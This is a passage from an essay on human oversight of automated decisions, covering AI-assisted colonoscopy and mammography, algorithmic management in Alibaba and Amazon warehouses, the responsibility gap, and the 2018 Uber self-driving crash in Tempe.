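The results with AI also raise doubts about whether doctors lost skill. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before, when they worked without it. Lost skill might explain this if the AI made up for only part of the loss, but a simpler explanation is that the patients or the workload had changed on all days.

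The researchers instead suggest that using AI may weaken doctors' unaided work, so that trials comparing doctors' work with and without AI exaggerate its benefit. This is possible, but it depends on AI having caused the fall they found, which their study cannot establish. In a published reply to letters about the paper, they called the study hypothesis-generating.

Even if the effect was real, the doctors might not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27 years' experience and were unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may have got used to waiting for the AI's mark, a habit that is probably easier to break than a lost skill is to relearn. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors might instead shift attention to other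 tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors did those other tasks better.

Later evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

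| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly afterwards, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The results make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely for the experienced doctors, but a smaller fall is possible. The Norwegian measure also excluded the smallest growths, so it could have missed a decline in finding those.

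In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo, Ide and colleagues (2025) compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without it over three years at one Japanese hospital. Detection in the unaided procedures did not decline. But in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noticed that doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths.

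The Japanese researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were only 31 such cancers without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so a doctor would hardly need AI to see them. The researchers think the two groups of patients probably differed in some way they hadn't measured. That is plausible, but the possibility of such a difference also means their study can't prove that AI is harmless.

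### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence for AI in image reading comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Gommers and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and most went to one radiologist while the riskiest went to two. The radiologists could also see the areas that the software had marked as suspicious.

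Sánchez (2026) reviews the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, and AI reduced their reading workload by 44%.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, from 1.76 to 1.55, and that fall could be due to chance. Many of the extra cancers would probably have grown too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment that some women never needed. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

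Even so, the trial is much better evidence of AI's overall effect on screening than the small experiments are. It randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, and the AI's mistakes arose naturally, on ordinary patients. The trial did not test whether radiologists became worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

### How the average can improve while checking gets worse

The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes an earlier eye-tracking study by Gommers, in which AI helped radiologists detect cancer more accurately and devote more attention to suspicious areas. This shift in attention is useful when the AI has marked the cancer, but it can draw radiologists' attention away from a cancer the AI hasn't marked.

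Suppose 100 women have cancer and the AI marks 85 of the cancers. The figures below are invented, except the detection rates for unmarked cancers, which are close to those in Taib's experiment.

| Situation | Marked cancers found | Unmarked cancers found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 63 of 85 | 11 of 15 | 74 |
| With AI, less careful about unmarked areas | 77 of 85 | 6 of 15 | 83 |
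| With AI, as careful as before | 77 of 85 | 11 of 15 | 88 |
| Less careful, and the AI marks only 60 | 54 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 70 |

In the second row, the radiologist misses nine fewer cancers overall with AI, despite finding five fewer of those the AI failed to mark. A hospital that looked only at the total would be right to keep the AI, but it would not see that careful checking could have found five more.

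In the last row, the AI has become less accurate, perhaps because the hospital bought a new scanner that produces slightly different images. The radiologist does worse with AI than without it. With these detection rates, AI stops being helpful once it marks fewer than about 68% of cancers.

Pesapane recalls that American hospitals widely adopted an older generation of software for marking mammograms, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit. He thinks part of the problem was how radiologists read mammograms with it.

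*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' clinics. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at clinics that received AI, and fell slightly at those that did not. An accompanying editorial warned that AI could become a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until they had to work without AI.

van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. This would reveal a loss of unaided skill, but not whether doctors still catch the AI's mistakes while using it. Screening programmes could learn something about that from interval cancers. For each one, they could go back to the earlier mammogram and check whether the cancer was visible, whether the AI had marked it, and what the radiologist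 did.

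## Algorithms in warehouses and delivery

When software chooses too small a box, a warehouse packer finds out in seconds because the items don't fit, whereas a screening programme may wait years to learn that a radiologist and an AI both missed a cancer. Warehouses also handle huge numbers of similar packages, so researchers can run randomised experiments on people doing their ordinary jobs.

Workers who collect items in a warehouse take instructions from software, whereas intelligence analysts and surgeons at least formally supervise it. The scanner that displays the instructions may also record how quickly the worker carries them out.

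### Decisions that nobody makes one by one

Logistics software decides or recommends many things, and people discover its mistakes at very different speeds.

| Decision | What the software produces | How a mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Stock order | When to reorder a product, and how much | Empty shelves or unsold goods, days or weeks later |
| Box choice | Which items to pack in which box | The items don't fit, within seconds |
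| Task assignment | A list of items for one worker to collect | Some workers get harder lists, but may never compare them |
| Route | The order of a driver's stops | The drive takes longer, but the driver never sees the shorter one |
| Pace target | How much a worker should get done in an hour | Workers rush, make errors or fall behind |
| Warning | A notice that a worker was too slow or idle | The worker objects, if anyone will listen |

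Automatic stock orders show how people can lose sight of a decision. Suppose a shop sells ten units of a product a day and waits five days for a delivery. It needs 50 units to cover the wait, and if it keeps 20 more for safety, the software places an order whenever stock falls to 70. Somebody chose the margin of 20, but afterwards staff see only the deliveries.

The volume of instructions also makes it impractical to review each one. Bai, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, studied 50 workers at a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. In about two weeks, these workers received nearly 4,500 lists of about 20 items each, or some 90,000 instructions to fetch an item. A manager who spent five seconds reviewing each instruction would have needed about 125 hours.

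People exercise judgement when they write the rule and when a worker or manager departs from it. Nobody claims to have reviewed the instructions, so this isn't rubber-stamping.

### Packers who chose a bigger box

Alibaba's packing software specifies which items workers should put in each box, and in what order, to limit wasted space. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some departures were what the researchers call information deviations, in which packers had information the software lacked and found a better solution. Others were complexity deviations, in which the instructions would have worked, but the packer couldn't follow them exactly or chose not to.

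An information deviation is a correct override. A complexity deviation isn't quite algorithm aversion, because a packer can believe the smaller box would work and still prefer one that closes easily. Deviations slowed the work, presumably because packers often had to give up on one box and fetch another.

The researchers then used a machine-learning model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a bigger box, and the software adjusted its instructions for those packages in advance. Sun and colleagues tested this in a large field experiment at Alibaba, randomly assigning orders to the old or the new software. On the targeted packages, workers switched to a bigger box 29.5% of the time with the old software and 23.8% with the new. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. Olin Business School's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020)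 puts the possible saving at more than $2.6 million a year.

The new software probably wastes some cardboard. Even with the old software, workers packed about 70% of the targeted packages without switching to a bigger box, so some packages will now get more room than they need. Packers notice at once when a box is too small, but they have no reason to complain about one that is too large, because it closes without trouble. A company that learned only from switches to bigger boxes could end up shipping a lot of empty space.

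### Work that seems to come from a machine

Bai and colleagues tested whether workers care if a person or an algorithm assigns their work. Pickers, the workers who collect items, used to take a printed list from a pile on a table. For 15 days, half of the 50 workers instead got each list by scanning a barcode, and the other half got it from a person. Olin Business School explains that this person secretly followed the same algorithm, so neither group's lists were harder.

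Workers who got their lists from the machine rated the process fairer than the other group did, by about one standard deviation. If ratings followed a bell curve, a typical worker with a machine-assigned list gave a higher rating than about 84% of the other group. Workers with machine-assigned lists also picked 17.9% more efficiently, or 15.6% after the researchers adjusted for demographics, time of day and workload. The gain lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with different workers gave similar results.

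UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports the researchers' warning that fifty workers is a small sample. Neither group kept using the old pile of printed lists, so the experiment can't show whether the machine made people work faster or the human distributor made them work more slowly. Workers may suspect a human distributor of giving friends the easy lists, even if the distributor doesn't.

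In Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, Bai attributes the gain to workers' belief that the procedure was fair rather than to fairer results. The workers had no obvious way to check that belief. An employer whose software favoured certain people might get the same goodwill, at least until workers compared their lists. Since these workers earned an hourly wage, the company got about a sixth more work for the same pay.

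Other research is divided. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) cites several studies in which productivity rose under AI management, particularly among people who expected a human manager to be biased. Other studies found that people felt automated evaluations lacked respect and empathy. The paper attributes part of the disagreement to laboratory experiments that fail to reproduce real AI management. Its own experiment found that AI-managed workers accepted lower pay without losing motivation, a result that favours employers more than workers.

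### When overriding helps

Managers who override software can make results worse on average but better in particular cases. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a car-parts retailer that let its merchants override a data-driven tool. The overrides significantly reduced profits overall. The merchants did worse than the tool on mature and declining products, but better on products whose sales were still growing.

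A likely reason is that the growing products had less history for the tool to learn from. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a study of a large retailer, also found that managers improved forecasts when data were scarce or conditions uncertain. They made forecasts worse when they gave in to pressure from others or had the wrong incentives.

The average is therefore a poor guide to whether a company should allow overrides. Suppose managers' overrides gain $5 on each of 100 new products and lose $2 on each of 900 established ones. The company does best if it allows overrides only for the new products, which gains $500. Allowing them all loses $1,300, and forbidding them all gains nothing.

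It can also be hard to tell a bad override from a good one. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers postponed orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders that it didn't. The researchers link these overrides to behavioural biases. But any manager who disagrees with the system about timing has to do one or the other, so only the resulting stock levels can show whether the managers were wrong.

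Drivers depart from plans much more often than Alibaba's packers. At a large soft-drinks company in Mexico and the United States, three out of four deliveries did not follow the planned sequence, according to Supply Chain Management Review. Li and Phillips, who carried out the study at MIT, found that drivers with more customers to visit were more likely to deviate and to lengthen the route.

Counts like this can exaggerate disobedience. If a driver makes the last delivery first and then follows the plan exactly, every stop is out of its planned position. Yu (2025), in a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, found that deviations were common but that most couriers' paths stayed close to the suggested ones.

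In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) examined 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai over six months. They predicted travel times between stops, computed the fastest route through each courier's remaining stops, and compared it with the route the courier took. On average, the predicted travel time for the courier's route was 91% longer than for the fastest route, with a median of 54%. The extra time was greater for inexperienced couriers and on longer routes.

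Couriers tended to go to the nearest stop, especially during rush hour and when they had many packages left. This can be a poor strategy even on a single street. Suppose a courier has three stops, which are two minutes east, three minutes west and eight minutes east of the starting point. Always going to the nearest remaining stop takes 2 + 5 + 11 = 18 minutes. Starting with the western stop takes 3 + 5 + 6 = 14 minutes.

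The Shanghai study doesn't show that couriers rejected good advice, because the researchers computed the routes themselves and didn't know what navigation tools the couriers had. They also optimised only for travel time, but a courier may take a longer route to reach an office while someone is there to sign, which saves a second visit. Actual travel times were on average 98% longer than predicted. The researchers take this as a sign that couriers didn't know more about traffic than the software did, but it could also mean that the predictions left out things that slow couriers down.

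Amazon has tried to learn from drivers who change its routes. In 2021 it ran a research challenge in which teams had to predict the order of stops its drivers had followed, rather than find the shortest route. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021) describes one entry, which looked for patterns in good routes, such as the order in which drivers visited different zones, and made the route planner follow them. The entry's stated aim was to quickly compute efficient routes that drivers are happy to follow. As Alibaba did with its boxes, Amazon treated departures from its routes as information. The risk is that the software also learns the drivers' bad habits.

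### Amazon's managers and the staffing software

Amazon is testing software that recommends moving warehouse workers from overstaffed areas to busier ones. The tool rechecks staffing about every three minutes, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Business Insider reported in July 2026 that internal documents and messages showed managers ignoring the recommendations and finding ways around them.

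One manager asked engineers in writing to turn the system off at once and promised to explain later. Minutes afterwards, a product manager agreed to switch off enforcement temporarily, according to newmoney's *Amazon*, a Greek account of the report. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* lists the managers' complaints that the software cut staff after brief dips in the number of packages, took people away from critical areas, and left some with nothing to do while different systems synchronised.

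Another manager asked whether the software took into account that a tall, heavy man was better at chasing packages than a 67-year-old woman who weighed under 100 pounds. The manager's belief could be useful, since software that treats workers as interchangeable may give someone a job she can't do safely. It could also be a prejudice about age and sex that keeps a capable worker out of a job, and Bai's pickers might well have preferred the software.

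The managers also had other motives. ITHome's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, says Amazon's documents described sites that kept too many staff and hid hours by editing time records. A manager whose area gets more done with extra people has a reason to keep them even if another area needs them more.

According to one document, Amazon could not meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy unless managers had to follow it. This is partly right, because if managers override the software whenever they expect trouble, nobody sees what would have happened had they followed it. But Amazon could find out by enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and comparing the results with those from other shifts, much as Sun and colleagues did with boxes. Enforcing them everywhere would remove that comparison, along with the overrides that show where the software goes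 wrong.

Another planning document went further, calling enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism," according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*. Amazon told Business Insider that the report's premise was incorrect. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of American sites, managers still made the final staffing decisions, and some of the quoted material came from an early planning document. If Amazon removed the managers' power to refuse, the tool would change from a decision-support system into an autonomous one, even with a manager still on the floor.

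### Warnings and dismissals

Amazon has also used software to help decide who keeps a job. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* describes a system that tracked productivity and could issue termination notices to workers who kept missing targets. A lawyer for Amazon wrote in a 2018 letter to the US labour relations board that the company had fired "hundreds" of workers. Amazon said it was "absolutely not true" that software alone fired people, because managers could intervene.

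Amazon relied largely on workers' scanners to measure their speed and "time off task", the minutes they could not account for. Raw Story's *New documents reveal harsh scrutiny Amazon workers toil under in warehouses* reports that Amazon could give a worker a written warning for 30 such minutes in a day, and fire them for 120 minutes in one day or for 30 minutes on three days within a year. Time spent in the toilet, talking to colleagues or walking to the wrong floor could count.

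Shift managers had to use the tool to find and write up the worst offender under them each shift. Taken literally, this rule requires a write-up even when everyone works well. PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers* describes a system in Canada called ADAPT that set changing targets from scan data and automatically identified workers for "termination".

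The data show that a scanner was idle for 25 minutes, but not whether the worker was asleep, ill, or helping a colleague who had fallen. A manager can ask the worker for the reason, but this can change the outcome only if the manager believes the answer and has the authority to cancel the warning. A manager who only confirms the idle time adds nothing to what the software has already recorded.

Managers didn't always have much contact with workers. BloombergQuint quotes Maju Kuruvilla, a former Amazon engineering executive, as saying the company had noticed years earlier that managers sometimes became little more than "faces behind laptops". Amazon said most of its warehouse processes allowed human oversight or intervention.

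People did sometimes intervene. A former manager who worked there until early 2022 said that the human resources department routinely cancelled write-ups, and that "It was almost impossible to get fired as a worker," according to Fortune (2022). This contradicts the picture of software that fires people automatically and without exception, but Amazon was short of workers at the time. If staff cancelled warnings because they couldn't find replacements, they corrected the software's mistakes only by accident, and the same worker with the same excuse might lose the job in a year when applicants were plentiful.

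Other mistakes came from the software that handled leave. Kantor, Weise and Ashford (2021) report in *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* that it wrongly sent notices accusing workers of abandoning their jobs, and that staff scrambled to reverse them. According to the NZ Herald's version of the investigation, Amazon acknowledged some inadvertent firings but declined to say how many people were affected. Without that number, or the share of notices that staff cancelled, outsiders cannot tell how well staff corrected the software's mistakes.

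### The French fine and the appeal

France's data protection authority, CNIL, examined the scanner system and, on 27 December 2023, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million. In *Employee monitoring* (2024), CNIL accepts that the demands of Amazon's business can justify using scanners to manage the work, but objects to three indicators. "Stow Machine Gun" flagged a worker who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, because haste can cause errors. "Idle time" recorded interruptions of ten minutes or more, and "latency" recorded those between one and ten minutes.

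CNIL argued that workers might have to justify even very short pauses. It also objected that Amazon kept every worker's detailed data for 31 days. It said supervisors could use live data to see problems as they arose, and weekly summaries would be enough to assess and train people. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* reports CNIL's view that Amazon could run its warehouses without collecting so much personal data.

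Amazon strongly disagreed with the findings and denied that employees had to account for their breaks, according to SWFI's *Amazon Warehouse Data Collection Deemed “Intrusive”* (2024). The company appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million.

According to PPC Land, the court found all three indicators lawful. It reasoned that the speed indicator was used to find storage errors and did not impose a pace, and that the idle-time indicator ignored short pauses. It said the latency indicator covered only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks, a narrower description than CNIL's. But it agreed that Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep all the indicators for 31 days, and called this serious negligence. Amazon did not contest other breaches, including a failure to inform temporary workers properly.

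The court's distinction between detecting errors and imposing a pace is reasonable in principle, but whether it holds in a warehouse depends on how supervisors use the data. An indicator meant to find misplaced items can become a measure of the worker if it appears in a weekly assessment. The ruling concerned what data Amazon could collect and keep. It did not decide whether any particular warning was fair, nor did it apply the EU's separate rules on automated management.

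Deleting data sooner protects workers' privacy, but it may remove evidence they need. Someone who receives a warning three weeks after a scanner broke down would want the record from that day. An employer could meet both needs by keeping the records behind each warning until the appeal deadline has passed, and deleting or summarising the rest.

### Supervising a machine and being managed by one

The safeguards that suit choosing boxes and routes don't necessarily suit warnings. When software picks a bad box, the packer loses a few seconds and can correct the mistake, and the company soon has thousands of similar cases to learn from. Small errors can still add up to a lot of time. One wasted second on each of a million packages comes to about 278 hours, but a company can reasonably tolerate that while it improves the software.

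A wrong warning does much more harm to the person who gets it, and the employer gets poor feedback about the mistake. Someone who loses a job unfairly usually leaves without correcting the data. Someone who gets an unfair warning may work faster out of fear, and the warning will then appear to have worked in the company's figures. Even a system that is 99.9% accurate makes many mistakes when it assesses a large workforce. If an employer assesses 100,000 workers every week and wrongly warns one in 1,000, it issues 5,200 unfair warnings a year.

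Automation bias also poorly describes a picker who follows a wrong instruction. The picker may well have evidence against it, such as an item that obviously doesn't match the order. But checking takes time, and when the scanner measures interruptions, that time can count against the worker. A picker who stops to verify an instruction may look idle, whereas verifying a target is part of an analyst's job.

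Employers can make it easier for workers to question instructions by letting them report a suspected error on the scanner and stopping the clock when they do. Some workers might file false reports to get a rest, but employers could detect this by checking a sample. Without such an option, the low rate at which workers question instructions is poor evidence of whether they trust the software.

Managers may come under the same pressure. ITHome reports that Amazon has begun to track manual changes to its staffing recommendations more closely. That could help engineers learn which overrides are right. But if the company also evaluates managers by how often they override, managers will have a reason to accept recommendations they think are wrong, like the judges and doctors who follow risk scores to protect themselves.

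## Whom people blame when a machine's advice goes wrong

People who follow software's advice to protect themselves succeed only if others blame someone else when the advice turns out badly. Some philosophers argue that perhaps nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that people tend to blame the person closest to the machine, who often had little control over it.

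### The responsibility gap

As Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004), people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary product, someone usually meets both conditions. If a man burns down his house with a candle that burned normally, he is responsible because he knew a candle could start a fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

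A machine that keeps learning after its sale is harder to fit into this scheme. Some tall buildings have lifts that learn where to wait from passenger traffic. Suppose one of them leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. Nobody in the building told the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had since changed its own settings. The delay doesn't prove that anyone designed the lift badly either, since a machine that learns by trial and error will make some errors. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where nobody can justly be held responsible for what the machine did.

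But a manufacturer can know that a machine will make mistakes without knowing which ones. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the lift company might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the danger. The same reasoning applies to Lavender. The army reportedly knew that about 10% of the names were wrong, so it could be held responsible for accepting that rate and reducing the checks, even though nobody could say in advance which names were wrong.

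Compensating people is easier than assigning blame. Matthias points out that insurance and taxes already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Money might satisfy the executive's company, but a bereaved family usually also wants to know who decided what, and why.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the killing, and that armies owe this even to their enemies. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers it has correctly identified as surrendering. It does so for its own reasons, such as to avoid having to guard prisoners.

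The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets, in which case Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. Blaming the commander who sent the aircraft seems fairer, since an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose where to land, and the more the aircraft makes its own choices, the less fair it is to punish the commander for them. Punishing the aircraft itself would mean something only if it could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy, and then sending it to war in place of a soldier would no longer prevent suffering.

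Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't control but are too young to be held responsible for those choices. He concludes that using the weapons would be unfair either to their victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

The argument applies only to machines far more independent than any weapon described so far. Sparrow himself considers the autonomous weapons of his day comparable to artillery, and a commander who launches a drone into a town knowing that its software confuses tractors with tanks can be held responsible for that reckless choice. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. They ask whether such weapons distribute the risks of war fairly, and argue that some could. This only partly answers Sparrow's point about respect, because risk can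 be distributed fairly without a family learning who decided to take the risk that killed their son.

Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve each strike would not entirely solve the problem. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer displays other aircraft as icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot still makes the decision but may have no way to make it well. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in much the same position.

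### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can absorb the blame for a machine and so protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the blocked pipe that started the accident but kept the plant running.

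Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilots the specified time to take over. Elish argues that the pilots are therefore the only part of the system that can officially fail.

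Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, which came to light only after months of inquiry. Elish expects operators to be blamed most just after a sudden, highly publicised accident, when people want an explanation and few facts are available.

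She chose these cases to illustrate a concept, so they don't show how often blame is misplaced. She acknowledges that they don't show the operators were blameless either. A car crash in Arizona tests the idea better, because investigators recorded what both the machine and the person were doing.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

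The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
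| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

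The sensors worked, but each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber did expect its human operators to anticipate such crossings, and they practised for them in training.

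Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay before braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software used that second to check the hazard or to let the operator act, but it did not warn her that the second had begun. If the maximum braking it allowed could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

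Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard braking system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so real results might have been worse, but it suggests that Uber had removed a valuable safeguard.

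Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no interaction.

The operator could probably have prevented the death. The car was about 107 metres away when it first detected Herzberg, and nothing blocked the view. At the car's speed, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the road allowed would have stopped in roughly 51 metres. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

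Uber, however, had made inattention more likely and harder to discover. In the autumn of 2017 it replaced the two-person crew in each car with one person doing both jobs, which let it run more cars. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Supervisors could check video of the operators but rarely did, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. The few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, so Uber should have known that the problem went beyond one operator.

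Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. People did badly at this kind of monitoring in the flight experiments, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But her longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came more than 23 minutes before the crash, so she had not started the shift alert and then slowly lost concentration. Better supervision, or a second person in the car, seems more promising than a shorter shift.

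The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it cited included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), the board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first.

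The NTSB investigates causes and does not assign legal blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

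The case supports Elish's account of who gets blamed, but less clearly her account of why the blame is unfair. The day after the crash, two months before the NTSB's preliminary report described the software's failures, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and that the driver, Vasquez, might face charges. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because she could have put her phone away and had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who had misleading instruments. But it was unfair that only she was prosecuted, since others had designed a system that relied on one unsupervised person to stay alert.

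Uber's later changes show how much the company could have done to prevent the crash. It put a second person back in the car, changed the software so that it no longer discarded an object's earlier positions, and removed the braking delay. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

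Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury had to weigh her conduct against Uber's. In American malpractice trials, jurors often decide whether a doctor met the standard of care, the skill and care that a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would provide. Researchers have begun to test how AI advice affects that judgement.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every story, the treatment the doctor chose harmed the patient.

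| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Treatment given |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Accepts | Standard |
| Standard care | Rejects | Unusual |
| Unusual care | Accepts | Unusual |
| Unusual care | Rejects | Standard |

When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. This could simply reflect a preference for standard care, because the doctors who rejected the advice gave unusual treatment. But when the AI recommended unusual treatment, participants judged doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care no more favourably than those who followed it. Disagreeing with the AI seems to have removed much of the protection that standard care would normally give.

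Legal scholars had worried that doctors would avoid useful AI because following unusual advice would expose them to lawsuits. These results suggest the worry was exaggerated.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The stories differed only in what participants learned about AI. The table gives the share who sided with the patient by finding that the radiologist had not met the duty of care.

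| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

An AI that had found the problem hurt the radiologist's case much more than an AI that had missed it helped. Compared with using no AI, the share of people siding with the patient was 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer when the AI had found the problem. When the AI had missed it, the share was only 6 and 2 points lower, differences that could easily be due to chance.

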